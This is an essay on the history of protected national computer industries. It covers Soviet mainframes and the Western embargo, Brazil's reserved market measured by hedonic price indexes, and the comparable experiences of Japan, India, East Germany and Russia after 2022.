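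The El'brus is the best test of what Soviet designers could do. Burtsev's team borrowed ideas from the American firm Burroughs, such as hardware that supports high-level programming languages, but designed the machine from scratch. Unlike the Burroughs computer, the El'brus could carry out several arithmetic operations at once within a single processor. On one large physics problem, an El'brus-2 processor ran about 2.5 times as fast as a large Ryad, the ES-1066, with the same official speed rating. On a standard set of scientific programs, an American Cray X-MP processor was 5.7 times as fast as an El'brus-2 processor. The Cray's clock also ran about five times as fast, so most of the difference came from faster circuits rather than a better design. Nobody verified the Soviet figures independently, but they suggest that poor design was not what held Soviet computers back.

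The El'brus's component suppliers were a serious weak point. The team started in about 1970 and wanted fast chips modelled on Motorola's, but the electronics ministry could not yet supply them in quantity. They built the El'brus-1 with slower chips, and it passed its state tests only around 1980. The El'brus-2 needed the fast chips, and early on its engineers had to replace about five faulty multi-chip modules a day. When a later type of chip arrived, its ceramic frames cracked from the heat. Full production began in 1987. By then the El'brus depended on the same suppliers as the Ryads, despite its different design. The largest Ryad machines used much the same fast chips, and the El'brus used disks designed for the Ryads.

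Another Soviet design, the PS-2000, did much better. It had up to 64 simple processors that carried out the same instruction at once on different data, an approach its designers took from two American experimental machines. This suited the search for oil and gas, where computers apply the same calculation to huge numbers of seismic readings. The designers used chips already in production rather than the newest ones, and attached the processors to an existing Soviet minicomputer. The project began in 1976, and the designers worked closely with the factory, which started production in 1981 and made about 200 machines by 1989. For some tasks the PS-2000 reached 200 million simple operations a second, when the mainframes in series production had not reached 10 million. It was less useful for calculations that needed high precision.

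The same institute then developed a successor, the PS-2100, and wanted newer chips for it. Its engineers found no suitable ones, waited for the electronics ministry, and spent two years designing special chips themselves. The work started in 1982, and full production began in late 1990 or early 1991.

| Machine | Origin of the design | Needed new types of chip? | Approximate time to production |
|---|---|---|---|
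| PS-2000 | Soviet, with American ideas | No | 5 years |
| First Ryads | Copied from IBM | Yes | 5 to 6 years, in small numbers |
| PS-2100 | Soviet | Yes | 8 to 9 years |
| El'brus-1 | Soviet, with American ideas | No, after a change of plan | 10 years |
| El'brus-2 | Soviet, with American ideas | Yes | 17 years |

The table covers only a handful of projects of very different sizes, and the first Ryads had enormous resources. Soviet sources reported that 300,000 people worked on the series across the bloc, more than the entire American computer industry employed. Still, the two PS machines make a fairly good comparison because the same institute designed both. Wolcott concluded more generally that projects took longest when they needed many new technologies at once. Whether the design was Soviet or American seems to have mattered less.

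Copying IBM's machines took up factory space, and good programmers spent years translating IBM's software. It also ended the separate development of general-purpose machines such as the Ural. Nobody can know how a Ural successor would have turned out, but it would have needed the same chips and disks as the Ryad, and a new operating system as well.

The Soviet Union's own designs did not keep pace with the frontier either. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union built five to ten El'brus-1s a year, about as many as the American firm Cray, which delivered seven supercomputers a year. But a full El'brus-1, with ten processors, ran at about 12 million operations a second, while the first Cray, from 1976, could reach 160 million. Wolcott estimated that Cray alone delivered dozens of times as much total computing power as the Soviet side, comparing the best years of each.

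### What the embargo explains

Western controls hurt most in manufacturing. In 1973 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had been trying without success to buy complete integrated-circuit plants, and that Washington had barred an American firm from selling it nearly $50 million worth of plants for magnetic tape and disk packs. Soviet industry therefore had to develop its own methods for the components in which it was weakest. In 1985 the CIA still thought that a complete foreign plant, or detailed production know-how, could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while.

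Some Western technology still got past the embargo. Soviet factories bought several dozen precision etching machines for circuit boards, mostly from the United States, and presses and drills from Britain. They reportedly bought two whole circuit-board plants from France. Western governments also let IBM sell System/360s to Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could inspect them.

One purchase shows the limits of buying a factory. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union paid a Japanese company to build a plant in Yerevan, Armenia, for plated-wire memory, which stores data in a thin magnetic film on wires. The contract included enough documentation to build duplicates. The company handed over the plant in December 1976, the same year it stopped making plated-wire memory. The plant could in theory make 120 million bits a year, more than the plants in Japan. In its first 18 months it made fewer than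 8 million, or about one megabyte, under 5% of its capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese equipment.

Buying the plant was defensible, because plated-wire memory keeps its contents without power and resists radiation, and American engineers used it in missiles and spacecraft for those reasons. But it was too expensive for ordinary computers, at about a dollar a bit when most other kinds of memory cost pennies or less. The Soviet Union got the technology despite the embargo, but the plant failed because it depended on Soviet suppliers that the contract did not cover.

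In 1985 the CIA listed the reasons for the Soviet lag, and nearly all of them were domestic. The first was central planning. Factory managers had to meet quotas for quantity, and retooling for a new product put those quotas at risk, so they preferred to keep making the old one. Many parts were made by only one factory, so customers who received late or faulty deliveries had no other supplier. Wolcott describes how the head of the El'brus institute, despite military backing for its projects, had to negotiate with each supplier through layers of ministry officials, sometimes up to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

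Because institutes kept their work secret from one another, teams solved the same problems separately and know-how spread slowly, even inside the country. Some officials also worried that too many computers would weaken the state's control over information.

The effect of limits on travel and foreign contacts is harder to measure, but the software and the ES-1050's circuit boards give some idea of it. In both cases Soviet engineers had plenty of Western literature but too few chances to talk to the people who had done the work. East Germany was under the same embargo and also had a planned economy, but its engineers had easier access to West German technology. The CIA judged the workmanship of its ES-1040 circuit boards close to Western standards. East German engineers may have been more skilled to begin with, so the comparison proves little about the effect of contact alone. It does show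 that the embargo can't fully explain why Soviet machines were poor.

The embargo helped some Soviet manufacturers. In the 1970s the American company Control Data sold large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industry, which was also the main customer for the PS-2000. The Carter administration began blocking such sales in 1977 and stopped them almost entirely after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. One of the PS-2000's designers told Wolcott that his team might have had no customers if the American machines had kept coming. The project had started before the restrictions tightened, so the controls enlarged its market but did not prompt its invention.

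By the early 1990s Soviet computer makers were losing their protection and their guaranteed customers. Trade within the bloc moved to world prices in 1991, Bulgaria stopped selling specialised processors to the Soviet Union, and state orders collapsed along with the budget. By the end of 1992 hardly anyone was ordering high-performance computers of Soviet design. Some owners of El'brus machines switched them off to save electricity, and others sold them for the precious metals inside.

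## Brazil's reserved computer market, measured by prices

From 1977 Brazil reserved its small-computer market for Brazilian-owned firms. These firms built most of their machines around imported microprocessors, and no foreign government tried to stop them, whereas Soviet engineers had to copy such parts. Brazil's computer prices are unusually well documented because a São Paulo newspaper printed them for eight years and two economists compared them with American prices.

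### How the reserve began

In 1970 no Brazilian company made computers. IBM and Burroughs imported or assembled them locally. Evans (1986), in *Informática, a metamorfose da dependência*, traces the origins of a Brazilian industry to a group of engineers who had studied electronics, often in the United States, and returned to find that the obvious job was selling for IBM. They found allies in the national development bank, which wanted a broader industrial base, and in the navy, which had bought British frigates full of electronics and worried about depending on foreigners to maintain them.

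The engineers had some basis for their confidence. In July 1972 a group at the University of São Paulo presented the Patinho Feio ("ugly duckling"), a computer with four kilobytes of memory. Somebody accidentally unplugged it during the demonstration, but according to Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, the navy and the bank were still impressed because the students had built it cheaply and clearly understood the design. A rival university had planned a far more ambitious machine that American technicians would partly build. The São Paulo group won the contract for a larger computer, and its work contributed to the first models of Cobra, a company that the state had founded in 1974 with the British firm Ferranti and a tiny Brazilian supplier. Cobra's first product, a Ferranti design, sold badly, and the development bank kept the company in business.

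The power to close Brazil's computer market came from CAPRE, an administrative body the government had set up to organize its own computer purchases. Computer imports grew by 600% between 1969 and 1974, and after the oil crisis Brazil was short of foreign currency. From December 1975, importing computers or parts for assembling them required CAPRE's approval. Nobody could assemble a computer in Brazil without imported parts, so CAPRE could also decide who made computers there.

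In 1976 IBM proposed to make a small computer, the System/32, in Brazil. It collected 400 statements of interest from customers and took its case to President Geisel. Brazilian buyers would have got a cheap, proven machine made locally, and by most accounts the government nearly agreed. Instead it held a competition that favoured Brazilian ownership and the transfer of technology. The big multinationals offered only to set up subsidiaries they would own outright. In June 1977 the government turned them down and chose five Brazilian firms to make minicomputers, the small machines of the day.

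In late 1979 a new agency, the Special Secretariat for Informatics (SEI), replaced CAPRE. It reported to the National Security Council, and many of its leaders had ties to the intelligence service. SEI's leaders distrusted CAPRE's engineers but ended up defending the reserve more aggressively than the engineers had. In October 1984 Congress put the policy into law, and the reserve was to last until 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil and Japan Reply to Criticism*.

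Foreign firms kept the market for large computers throughout. IBM's sales in Brazil were four times Cobra's in 1980 and more than six times Cobra's in 1983. SEI restricted the 4331, the smallest of IBM's mainframes, so tightly that customers had installed only 21 by 1982. Many customers then bought the larger and much more expensive 4341, and the number of 4341s in use nearly doubled in two years.

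### Minicomputers and microcomputers

The Brazilian minicomputer makers started with licensed foreign designs, which they planned to improve themselves. The leading American manufacturers refused to license anything, so the Brazilians had to choose among the remaining suppliers. Fujitsu reportedly never marketed the machine it licensed to one of them, and the French supplier of another went bankrupt. The Brazilian firms did improve these designs, but they could not keep up with changes abroad, and none managed the move to 32-bit machines. They sold 750 minicomputers in 1979 and 673 in 1983.

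Microcomputer sales, by contrast, rose from 18 in 1979 to 55,788 in 1983. One of the officials behind the 1977 decision told Evans that they had "the vision of the mini, but the luck of the micro". The difficult technology in a microcomputer is inside the microprocessor, which Intel, Zilog, Motorola and others sold to anybody, and a competent electronic engineer could do the rest. By 1982 more than fifty Brazilian firms had tried to enter the market. They first cloned Sinclair, Tandy and Apple machines, and later the IBM PC.

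The same agency gave both kinds of computer the same protection, so the contrast is good evidence that access to foreign components matters. It isn't a clean experiment, because microcomputers were also taking customers from minicomputers in other countries, and only five Brazilian firms made minicomputers while dozens competed in microcomputers. But the government drew the same lesson. In 1984 SEI approved a second round of foreign licences, and this time the Americans agreed. Digital Equipment licensed its VAX 11/750, and Data General, which had tried in 1977 to get Washington to break the reserve, licensed two of its machines. Evans thinks the Americans would never have agreed without the reserve. He also calls the new licences an admission that the plan to import a technology once and then develop it locally had failed.

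Even the microcomputer makers had to buy parts from Brazilian suppliers where these existed, and transistors, capacitors and picture tubes cost two to five times as much in Brazil as abroad. But Langer points out that cheap imported chips left Brazil's own chip-making laboratories with little to do.

### The dispute with Washington, and the end

President Reagan opened an investigation of Brazil's policy in September 1985 and ruled in October 1986 that it unreasonably burdened American trade. He suspended parts of the case when Brazil promised to apply its law more flexibly. In September 1987 SEI refused to let six Brazilian companies license MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system for personal computers, arguing that the Brazilian firm Scopus already sold a functional equivalent. The Los Angeles Times' *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil* reports that the Scopus program resembled MS-DOS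 3.0 and that Microsoft had since released versions 3.2 and 3.3. Under SEI's reasoning, a local equivalent of an older foreign product could block newer versions of that product.

On 13 November 1987, Reagan announced a ban on Brazilian computer products and tariffs on Brazilian exports to offset lost sales that he put at $105 million (Reagan Library, 1987). Brazil's Congress passed a more liberal software law within weeks, and Washington postponed the sanctions the next year. Brazil's ban on foreign small computers stayed in place.

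Opposition at home ended the market reserve. Car makers and other exporters wanted modern computer-controlled machine tools, and by the end of the 1980s few voters supported the policy. In *Brazil's "Reserved Market" Policy*, Assumpcao, a São Paulo computer engineer, recalls that the rules had already been waived for foreign workstations in 1988 because no Brazilian firm made any. Fernando Collor promised during his presidential campaign to dismantle the system and began doing so when he took office in March 1990. A law of October 1991 replaced protection with tax breaks for companies that manufactured and did research in Brazil, and the reserve expired in October 1992.

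### How prices can measure progress

Computer prices listed in a newspaper are a poor direct measure of technical progress because computers improved every year. A 1988 model was usually much better than a 1985 model at the same price. To account for this, economists use a hedonic price index. They estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or disk space, and then calculate how the price of a fixed set of features changes over time.

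Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, collected 2,461 prices for 513 Brazilian-made models from the *Folha de São Paulo*, covering October 1984 to July 1992. Their regression had roughly this form:

ln(price) = constant + γ(quarter) + *b*₁ ln(memory) + *b*₂ ln(hard disk) + … + effects of model age + error

The *b* terms give the value of each feature. For memory the estimate was 0.361, so a computer with twice the memory cost about 28% more. Other terms covered floppy-disk capacity, accessories, a monitor, the type of processor, the design the machine copied, and whether one of the ten largest firms made it. The γ term shows how the price of a machine with unchanged features has moved since the first quarter in the data. Using local prices adjusted for inflation, γ was −2.494 in the second quarter of 1992. Since *e*^(−2.494) is about 0.083,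 a machine with the same features then cost about a twelfth of what it had cost in late 1984.

Progress of about 27% a year is fast by almost any standard. Some of it came from Intel and other foreign suppliers, whose chips the Brazilian firms were buying, and the index cannot separate their contribution from that of the Brazilian firms.

The regression includes whether a processor handled 8, 16 or 32 bits at a time but not how fast it ran, so a faster machine at the same price would show up as no progress. It also has no measure of reliability, which seems to have mattered to buyers. A model that had been on sale for four years surprisingly cost about 39% more than a new one with the same features. The economists suggest that buyers were paying for a proven machine with a stable repair network at a time when many models disappeared within a year.

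### The effect of opening the market

After Collor took office, the price index in dollars fell by 15% a quarter, compared with 4.6% before. Firms cut prices and closed their least efficient product lines, while customers put off buying because they expected imports.

Part of that contrast comes from the exchange rate. Between 1990 and July 1992 the Brazilian currency fell further against the dollar than inflation would explain, which alone made Brazilian computers about 16% cheaper in dollars. In inflation-adjusted local currency, the decline in prices sped up less, from 6.6% a quarter to 9.4%. The acceleration came in 1991, when the price of a given machine fell 58% by this measure. It had fallen 28% in 1990, no faster than in some earlier years.

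Better engineering can't explain all of a 58% fall in one year. Some of it must have come from lower profit margins, and some from manufacturers clearing stock in a recession before imports arrived. The timing also suggests that the deadline for ending protection had more effect once firms believed it. The 1984 law had set that deadline eight years ahead, but prices fell fastest when firms could see that a president meant to keep to it.

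### How far behind Brazil was

Luzio and Greenstein compared Brazil with the frontier using an earlier hedonic study of American personal computers by Ernst Berndt and Zvi Griliches. In their published paper, Luzio and Greenstein (1995) conclude that Brazil advanced rapidly but more slowly than its potential foreign competitors, and typically lagged by three to five years. According to the working paper, Brazilian buyers in 1985 got about as much computer for their money as American buyers had in mid-1981. By 1990 the lag was more than five years, and after the market began to open it shrank to about four.

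The machines Brazilian firms sold are consistent with a lag of this size. IBM introduced its 16-bit PC in 1981, but 79% of the microcomputers legally made in Brazil in 1986 were still 8-bit. By 1990, nearly three-quarters were 16-bit.

The working paper's direct price comparison is more favorable to Brazil. It estimates the price of the average 1984 Brazilian machine in both countries, then tracks both prices over the following years.

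| Year | Brazilian price as a multiple of the American price | Legal microcomputer sales, $ million | Estimated loss to buyers, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1.87 | 127 | 80 |
| 1985 | 1.58 | 384 | 179 |
| 1986 | 1.43 | 746 | 277 |
| 1987 | 1.18 | 644 | 112 |
| 1988 | 1.27 | 279 | 68 |

These multiples are hard to reconcile with a lag of several years. A multiple of 1.27 would match a four-year lag only if American prices were falling by about 6% a year, and they were falling much faster. If American buyers got 25% more for their money each year, the same multiple would mean a lag of about one year.

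Other evidence is mixed. Tigre and Botelho's *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge* (1999) reports that price differences with the United States narrowed for all types of computer equipment between 1985 and 1989, and that by 1989 Brazilian microcomputers cost only 15% more than those in England and France. Evans mentions that by mid-1984 some Brazilian clones of older 8-bit machines were cheaper than the American originals. But if Brazil had already nearly caught up, the collapse in prices after the opening is difficult to explain. The price of a given Brazilian machine fell by about 70% during 1990 and 1991. Even if American prices were dropping by 30% a year, Brazilian prices would have had to start around 60% above them to finish level.

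The exchange rate is the most likely source of the confusion. Luzio and Greenstein converted prices at the official rate, which the government froze for several months in 1986 and again in early 1989 while local prices kept moving. A government that rations dollars also tends to set their official price below what people would pay, which makes local goods look too expensive in dollars. That would exaggerate the gap in some years, while the freezes distort the pattern from one year to the next. The published lag of three to five years is probably a fair description of the whole period, but I would put much less weight on its exact size in any given year.

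### What the reserve cost buyers

The last column of the table estimates how much better off Brazilian buyers would have been at American prices. Suppose *k* is the share of the Brazilian price that a buyer would have saved. Then:

loss = spending × *k* × (1 + 1.5*k* / 2)

Spending times *k* is what buyers would have saved on the computers they did buy. The second part of the bracket adds the value of the extra computers people would have bought at the lower price, assuming that a 1% price cut raises purchases by 1.5%. In 1986 *k* was 0.303, which gives a loss of $277 million on sales of $746 million.

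Over the five years, buyers lost $716 million, or 33% of spending on legal machines. The 1995 article gives a lower figure, close to 20%, which may be net of what Brazilian producers gained from the higher prices. Macmillan's economics textbook, which draws on the article, lists the same $80 million loss to consumers in 1984 but subtracts a $29 million gain to producers, for a net loss of $51 million. For 1986 it gives a net loss of $164 million. In both years the net loss is about 60% of the buyers' loss. If the same share held in the other years, the total net loss would be about $430 million, or 20% of spending. That would match the article's figure, but this explanation is an inference, since the article's abstract describes the 20% as a loss to buyers.

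Luzio and Greenstein consider their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out the benefits of a wider choice of models and the gains to companies that would have used better computers to make other things. But the estimate may also be too high, because the official exchange rate probably inflated Brazilian prices. Open borders would not have given Brazilians American prices either, since Brazilian shops still charged more than American ones after liberalization because of taxes and dealers' margins.

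The loss was small for the country as a whole, at most 0.1% of national income a year, but the companies and public offices that had to buy Brazilian paid a large surcharge on computers they needed.

### The smuggled machines

Many individuals and small firms avoided the higher price of legal computers by buying smuggled ones, which were also better by many accounts. These buyers had to rely on illegal repairers if something broke. Large companies and government agencies were too easy to raid to risk using smuggled machines, so they were the main customers for legal ones. One newspaper estimate put smuggled computers at 65% of the Brazilian PC market in 1991.

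The price study covers only legal models. It is still a sound measure of Brazil's industry, since smuggled computers were other countries' products, but it overstates the lag in the computers Brazilians actually used, possibly by a lot. Smuggling also left Brazilian firms with fewer sales to learn from. Even in 1986, a strong year, they made only 183,000 microcomputers. Ten large firms supplied about 80% of legal sales, an average of some 15,000 machines each, and dozens of smaller firms shared the rest.

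In 1997, after the ban had ended, the grey market still supplied more than a third of Brazil's PCs, including computers that small shops assembled from smuggled parts. By then buyers were avoiding taxes rather than a ban, so the 65% figure for 1991 is probably not all due to the reserve.

### Engineers, banks and the firms that lasted

Defenders of the reserve point out that its aim was to build Brazilian skills, which a price index doesn't measure. In 1983 foreign subsidiaries assigned 121 of their 2,810 university graduates in Brazil to research and development, while Brazilian-owned firms assigned 1,353 of their 3,942. Evans estimated that about 1,200 research jobs would not have existed if the multinationals had supplied the whole market. The number of computer companies rose from four in 1975 to more than 100 in 1985, and by 1984 the industry employed over 21,000 people, nearly a third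 of them in jobs that required a degree.

These figures measure effort and are weak evidence of what the engineers achieved. Much of their work was reverse engineering foreign machines that buyers elsewhere could purchase. Langer's history also shows that universities had trained the key people before 1977, in laboratories that grew out of earlier, mostly unsuccessful projects in physics and electronics. The reserve gave these already trained engineers work in their own field and probably drew others into it.

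The defenders' best example is bank automation. In the 1980s Brazil's banks competed hard for customers in a huge country with very high inflation, so they had strong reasons to process payments quickly across many branches. Between 1976 and 1981 the financial sector's share of the computers installed in Brazil rose from 6% to 27%. Bradesco, the largest bank, held 30% of the computer maker SID and was its main customer for banking systems. Itaú, the second largest, founded its own manufacturer, Itautec. By 1984 SID had overtaken state-backed Cobra as the largest Brazilian computer firm, and Itautec had become the third largest.

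Local firms had an advantage in bank automation that they lacked in ordinary PCs, because they were solving problems that foreign manufacturers had not designed for and could work out solutions with nearby customers. José Cassiolato, who studied the field for a 1992 book he edited with Hubert Schmitz, was among several researchers who concluded that Brazil's strength lay in designing applications rather than making hardware. Banking systems were also prominent among the exports of Brazilian-owned firms, which rose from almost nothing in 1982 to $18 million in 1984. By comparison, foreign subsidiaries had been exporting $200 million or more from Brazil each year.

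When the market opened, most Brazilian hardware firms closed, were bought by foreign companies or moved into services. Three that had grown by supplying banks, Itautec, SID and Procomp, survived. Itautec was still the second-largest PC maker in Brazil in 1997, behind the American company Compaq, while Cobra's share of the computer market had dropped from 4.6% in 1986 to less than 1%. Itautec and SID had wealthy parent groups as well as bank customers, so it is hard to tell how much what they learned under the reserve helped them survive.

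Users benefited from the opening of the market. PC prices halved between 1992 and 1996, and by 1998 Brazil had 6.8 million PCs, almost as many as China and India together. Employment in the industry fell from about 130,000 in 1988 to 100,000 in 1998, although sales more than doubled. Tigre and Botelho argue that some of the old investment proved useful later, because engineers who had done research under the reserve went on to build Brazil's internet businesses. They also cite the locally designed electronic voting system that Brazil used in its 1998 presidential election.

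Brazil's computer industry spent 4.8% of its sales on research in 1997, about the same share as Taiwan's, helped by the tax breaks in the 1991 law. But much of that money went to adapting foreign products to local needs, and many of the surviving manufacturers had broken up their design teams and now relied on contracts with foreign suppliers.

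## Protected industries in Japan, India, East Germany and present-day Russia

Brazil's microcomputer makers could buy almost any foreign chip but sold few machines, while Soviet engineers had a large home market but poor chips. Neither industry caught up with its foreign rivals. Japan's industry was also protected by import limits but did catch up, so its record may show what the others lacked.

### Japan's patents, rentals and deadline

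In the late 1950s Japan still relied on IBM and other foreign suppliers for computers, according to *Computers, Inc*, Anchordoguy's 1989 history of the industry. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which ran industrial policy, limited imports of IBM's computers and delayed the company's plans to build them in Japan. Under a 1960 deal, IBM licensed its basic patents to Japanese manufacturers for a royalty of no more than 5%, and the ministry let IBM manufacture in Japan but kept a say in which models it made.

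A patent licence makes copying legal but doesn't provide the know-how to build a computer, so most of the Japanese firms went to IBM's American competitors for that. Hitachi licensed designs from RCA, NEC from Honeywell and Toshiba from General Electric. Soviet planners later missed a similar chance with ICL and Siemens.

Japanese firms also had a cash problem because IBM rented out its computers, and its competitors had to do the same. Suppose a computer costs 100 million yen to build and rents for 2.5 million yen a month. Its maker waits 40 months to get its money back, and the faster its rentals grow, the more cash it needs. In August 1961 the government and seven manufacturers set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) to finance the rentals, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company(JECC)* (2020). JECC bought computers from the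 manufacturers and rented them to customers, using loans from a state investment fund, banks and life insurers.

As a condition of the government money, a computer maker had to buy back each machine that came off lease, at a value fixed in advance, according to Tech Monitor. A maker whose computers became outdated quickly would therefore have to buy many of them back. Customers could choose among seven makers, so the government was paying for Japanese computers without deciding which company made them.

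The early results were poor. In the early 1960s, Fujitsu and two partners set out to build a large computer in the government's first joint project, FONTAC, but IBM announced the System/360 before they could sell it. The company history *Fujitsu Limited* calls the project a complete commercial failure that left the Japanese further behind than when they started. It also argues that the firms could afford the failure because they knew more research money was coming. The ministry found customers for unproven machines by pressing industries it had helped before, such as cars and steel, according to *The Japanese Conspiracy* (1989), a House of Representatives polemic that quotes a Japanese computer executive named Kobayashi.

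In the early 1970s the Japanese government agreed, under American pressure, to open its computer market, and it ended import quotas in December 1975. Some officials wanted to prepare by merging all the manufacturers into one company. The government instead sorted them into three groups, with Fujitsu and Hitachi together in large computers, and subsidised new machines to compete with IBM's next series. Fujitsu and Hitachi continued to compete with each other for sales.

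Fujitsu also learned from Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of the System/360, who left IBM in 1970 to start his own company. Fujitsu invested in the company and manufactured its computers, the first of which reached a customer in 1975. That machine ran IBM's software and was faster than the largest general-purpose machine IBM was selling. In 1979 Fujitsu overtook IBM's Japanese subsidiary in computer sales within Japan. Some years later, a newspaper survey summarised by Tech Monitor found that IBM Japan had lost 1.7 points of market share to Fujitsu and Hitachi in a single year.

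By the late 1970s, within about four years of the end of the quotas, Japanese firms had closed the gap in mainframe hardware but not in software. In a 1982 sting, the FBI caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric buying stolen IBM documents, and in 1988 arbitrators set Fujitsu's total payments to IBM for software at more than $800 million. The Japanese companies were also weak at supporting customers abroad. Tech Monitor reported that in January 1987 IBM Japan took over support of the main foreign operations of Nomura Securities, a large Tokyo broker.

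### India after IBM

In the 1950s, engineers at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay designed TIFRAC, India's first attempt to build its own computer. A foreign exchange crisis in 1958 made larger memory units too expensive to import, and without them the computer was obsolete almost as soon as they finished it, according to MIT's *The tech revolution that wasn't*.

IBM dominated India's computer market, mostly by renting out reconditioned older machines. In 1973 India passed a law requiring most foreign companies to cut their stakes in Indian subsidiaries to 40%. IBM refused and left in 1978. In *Between Dependency and Autonomy*, a reissue of a 1980s book, Grieco (2023) argues that the departure was part of a longer shift between 1960 and 1980, when India became much better able to bargain with foreign computer companies.

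Meanwhile, the government had been protecting its own manufacturer, the Electronics Corporation of India (ECIL), which grew out of the atomic energy programme. ECIL designed minicomputers and had little domestic competition for most of the 1970s. Late in the decade the government let in private Indian firms such as HCL and DCM, which built small computers around imported microprocessors and soon overtook ECIL. This resembles the contrast between Brazil's minicomputers and microcomputers, and it has the same weakness as evidence. ECIL's new competitors were private, there were several of them, and they used a better kind of chip, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most.

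India's PARAM supercomputer is a clearer example. In the 1980s India asked to buy an American Cray, mainly to forecast the monsoon. The US government would approve only a smaller model, so in 1988 the Indian government set up a centre, C-DAC, to build a supercomputer at home. C-DAC finished the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The machine linked up to 256 transputers, British-designed processors that engineers could wire together in large numbers, and had a peak speed of about one billion calculations a second. Cray's Y-MP, released in 1988, could reach about 2.7 billion. Peak speed overstates the performance of a machine like PARAM, which gets near its peak only on problems that programmers can split into many equal parts.

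The American refusal quickly led to a new Indian computer. But India had lost access to a finished machine, and it still had access to processors. Its engineers did not have to make chips, only work out how to connect and program them, which a small team could do in three years. Later PARAMs used Intel and Sun processors. The designers of the Soviet PS-2000 had succeeded in much the same way.

India's largest success came in software, after the government relaxed its policy in the 1980s. Software exports grew by 33% a year from 1990, according to Mistree's *Making Electronics in India* (2019). HCL and Wipro, both protected computer makers, became two of the biggest exporters. They had hired and trained engineers behind the import barriers, so protection may deserve some credit, as it may for the Brazilian firms that served banks. But software companies also needed cheap foreign computers,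 which the old policy had kept out.

### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany could not license the foreign technology it needed, so it tried to steal it. In 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that the country was up to nine years behind the best foreign microelectronics (Marotz 2021, *On the way to world class*). The leadership declared microelectronics a key technology and spent billions of marks on it until 1989, while the Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, bought banned hardware and know-how in the West (files in the Stasi-Mediathek). Western buyers of East German machine tools, an important export, expected them to contain modern electronics.

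Some of East Germany's spying worked. *Out of Sight* (2008), a historian's study of the agent Gerhardt Ronneberger, describes how he obtained Toshiba's designs for memory chips and microprocessors. In March 1985 he paid a West German businessman 60,000 Deutschmarks for 3,000 chips and a computer monitor.

The Stasi also lost suppliers because of its suspicions. When one new contact delivered complicated embargoed goods quickly and without trouble, Ronneberger's case officer concluded that the contact must be working for Western intelligence. The Stasi set traps for the man for a year and found nothing, but stopped using him anyway.

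Even the successful thefts did little to narrow the gap. *Out of Sight* concludes that East German industry could not use most of the stolen technology. It also reports that in July 1985 a South Korean manufacturer offered 64-kilobit memory chips, by then an old type, for 2.70 to 3.20 East German marks each. East Germany's own cost 5.50 to 6.50 marks to make, about twice as much, although the ratio depends on how planners converted Korean prices into marks. Ronneberger's colleague admitted to the Koreans that the real reason for the purchase was to save face with the Politburo, the party's top committee, and the Koreans agreed to print an East German manufacturer's name on the chips.

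The one-megabit chip, the U61000, was much closer to the state of the art. The government ordered it in 1986 from a research centre in Dresden, which worked with the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena. The developers presented it to Erich Honecker, the country's leader, on 12 September 1988. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, some of the staff had swapped the original for a similar part shortly beforehand, and one of them still has the original.

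Toshiba had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years. Cutting the lag from nine years to two would have been a remarkable recovery, but the Dresden centre made the U61000 only in small runs, and Marotz reports that it would have cost a hundred times as much as the Western chip. East Germany's costs were therefore about twice those of Western producers for a mature chip and a hundred times as high for a new one. This is roughly what the learning curve predicts for a producer that can obtain a design but has little experience of making it.

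Besides designs, the U61000's developers covertly bought production equipment and even the chip's casing through third countries, according to Jungle World, a German weekly. It is less clear whether the U61000 was simply a copy of Toshiba's chip, which Jungle World treats as a rumour.

East Germany could make simple chips in bulk. Two of its plants, in Frankfurt an der Oder and Erfurt, produced 145 million integrated circuits in 1989, according to the encyclopedia article *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*. The Erfurt plant reached feature sizes of 3 micrometres in 1984 and 1.5 micrometres in 1990. Intel had sold processors with features of those sizes in 1978 and 1982, so by this measure the plant's lag behind Intel grew from six years to eight.

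After German reunification, the industry could sell few of its products on the world market, and the government agency in charge of East German state firms closed many plants in 1991. X-FAB, one of the companies that emerged from the industry, became an international contract chipmaker. Years later, its customers included Russian chip designers.

### Russia since 2022

Russia's two main processor designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics, had state customers who were supposed to prefer Russian products. MCST, which grew out of the institute that designed the Soviet El'brus, gave its own processors the same name. Baikal used designs licensed from the British company ARM. Neither company manufactured its own chips, and almost all of them were made by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer (Urusov 2023, *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*).

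TSMC stopped deliveries to Russia almost as soon as it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In June Taiwan banned exports to Russia of any chip with a clock speed above 25 megahertz or more than 144 pins, which covers practically every modern processor. Britain barred ARM from granting Baikal new licences. The United States banned selling Russia chips made anywhere with American tools, and the US commerce secretary threatened to all but shut down China's biggest chipmaker, SMIC, if it supplied Russia.

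The designers still had their blueprints, but every chip factory has its own design rules, and Urusov says that moving a chip to a different manufacturer is only slightly easier than designing a new one. Russia's best factory worked at 90 nanometres (nm), while TSMC had made the most advanced Elbrus at 16 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's CPU Substitution Plan Hits a Snag*.

The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that Russian firms had built 23,000 computers, servers and storage systems around Russian-designed chips that year. He said they would have built many more if foreign manufacturers had delivered processors they had already made (Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering 'Russian' Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022)). Taiwan seized 150,000 of Baikal's desktop processors. The company had made only 85,000 processors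 since 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Baikal has produced 85,000 of its CPUs since 2012*. Baikal then tried to have chips packaged in Russia, a step TSMC had previously arranged. TechSpot's *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate* reported that about half of them were defective.

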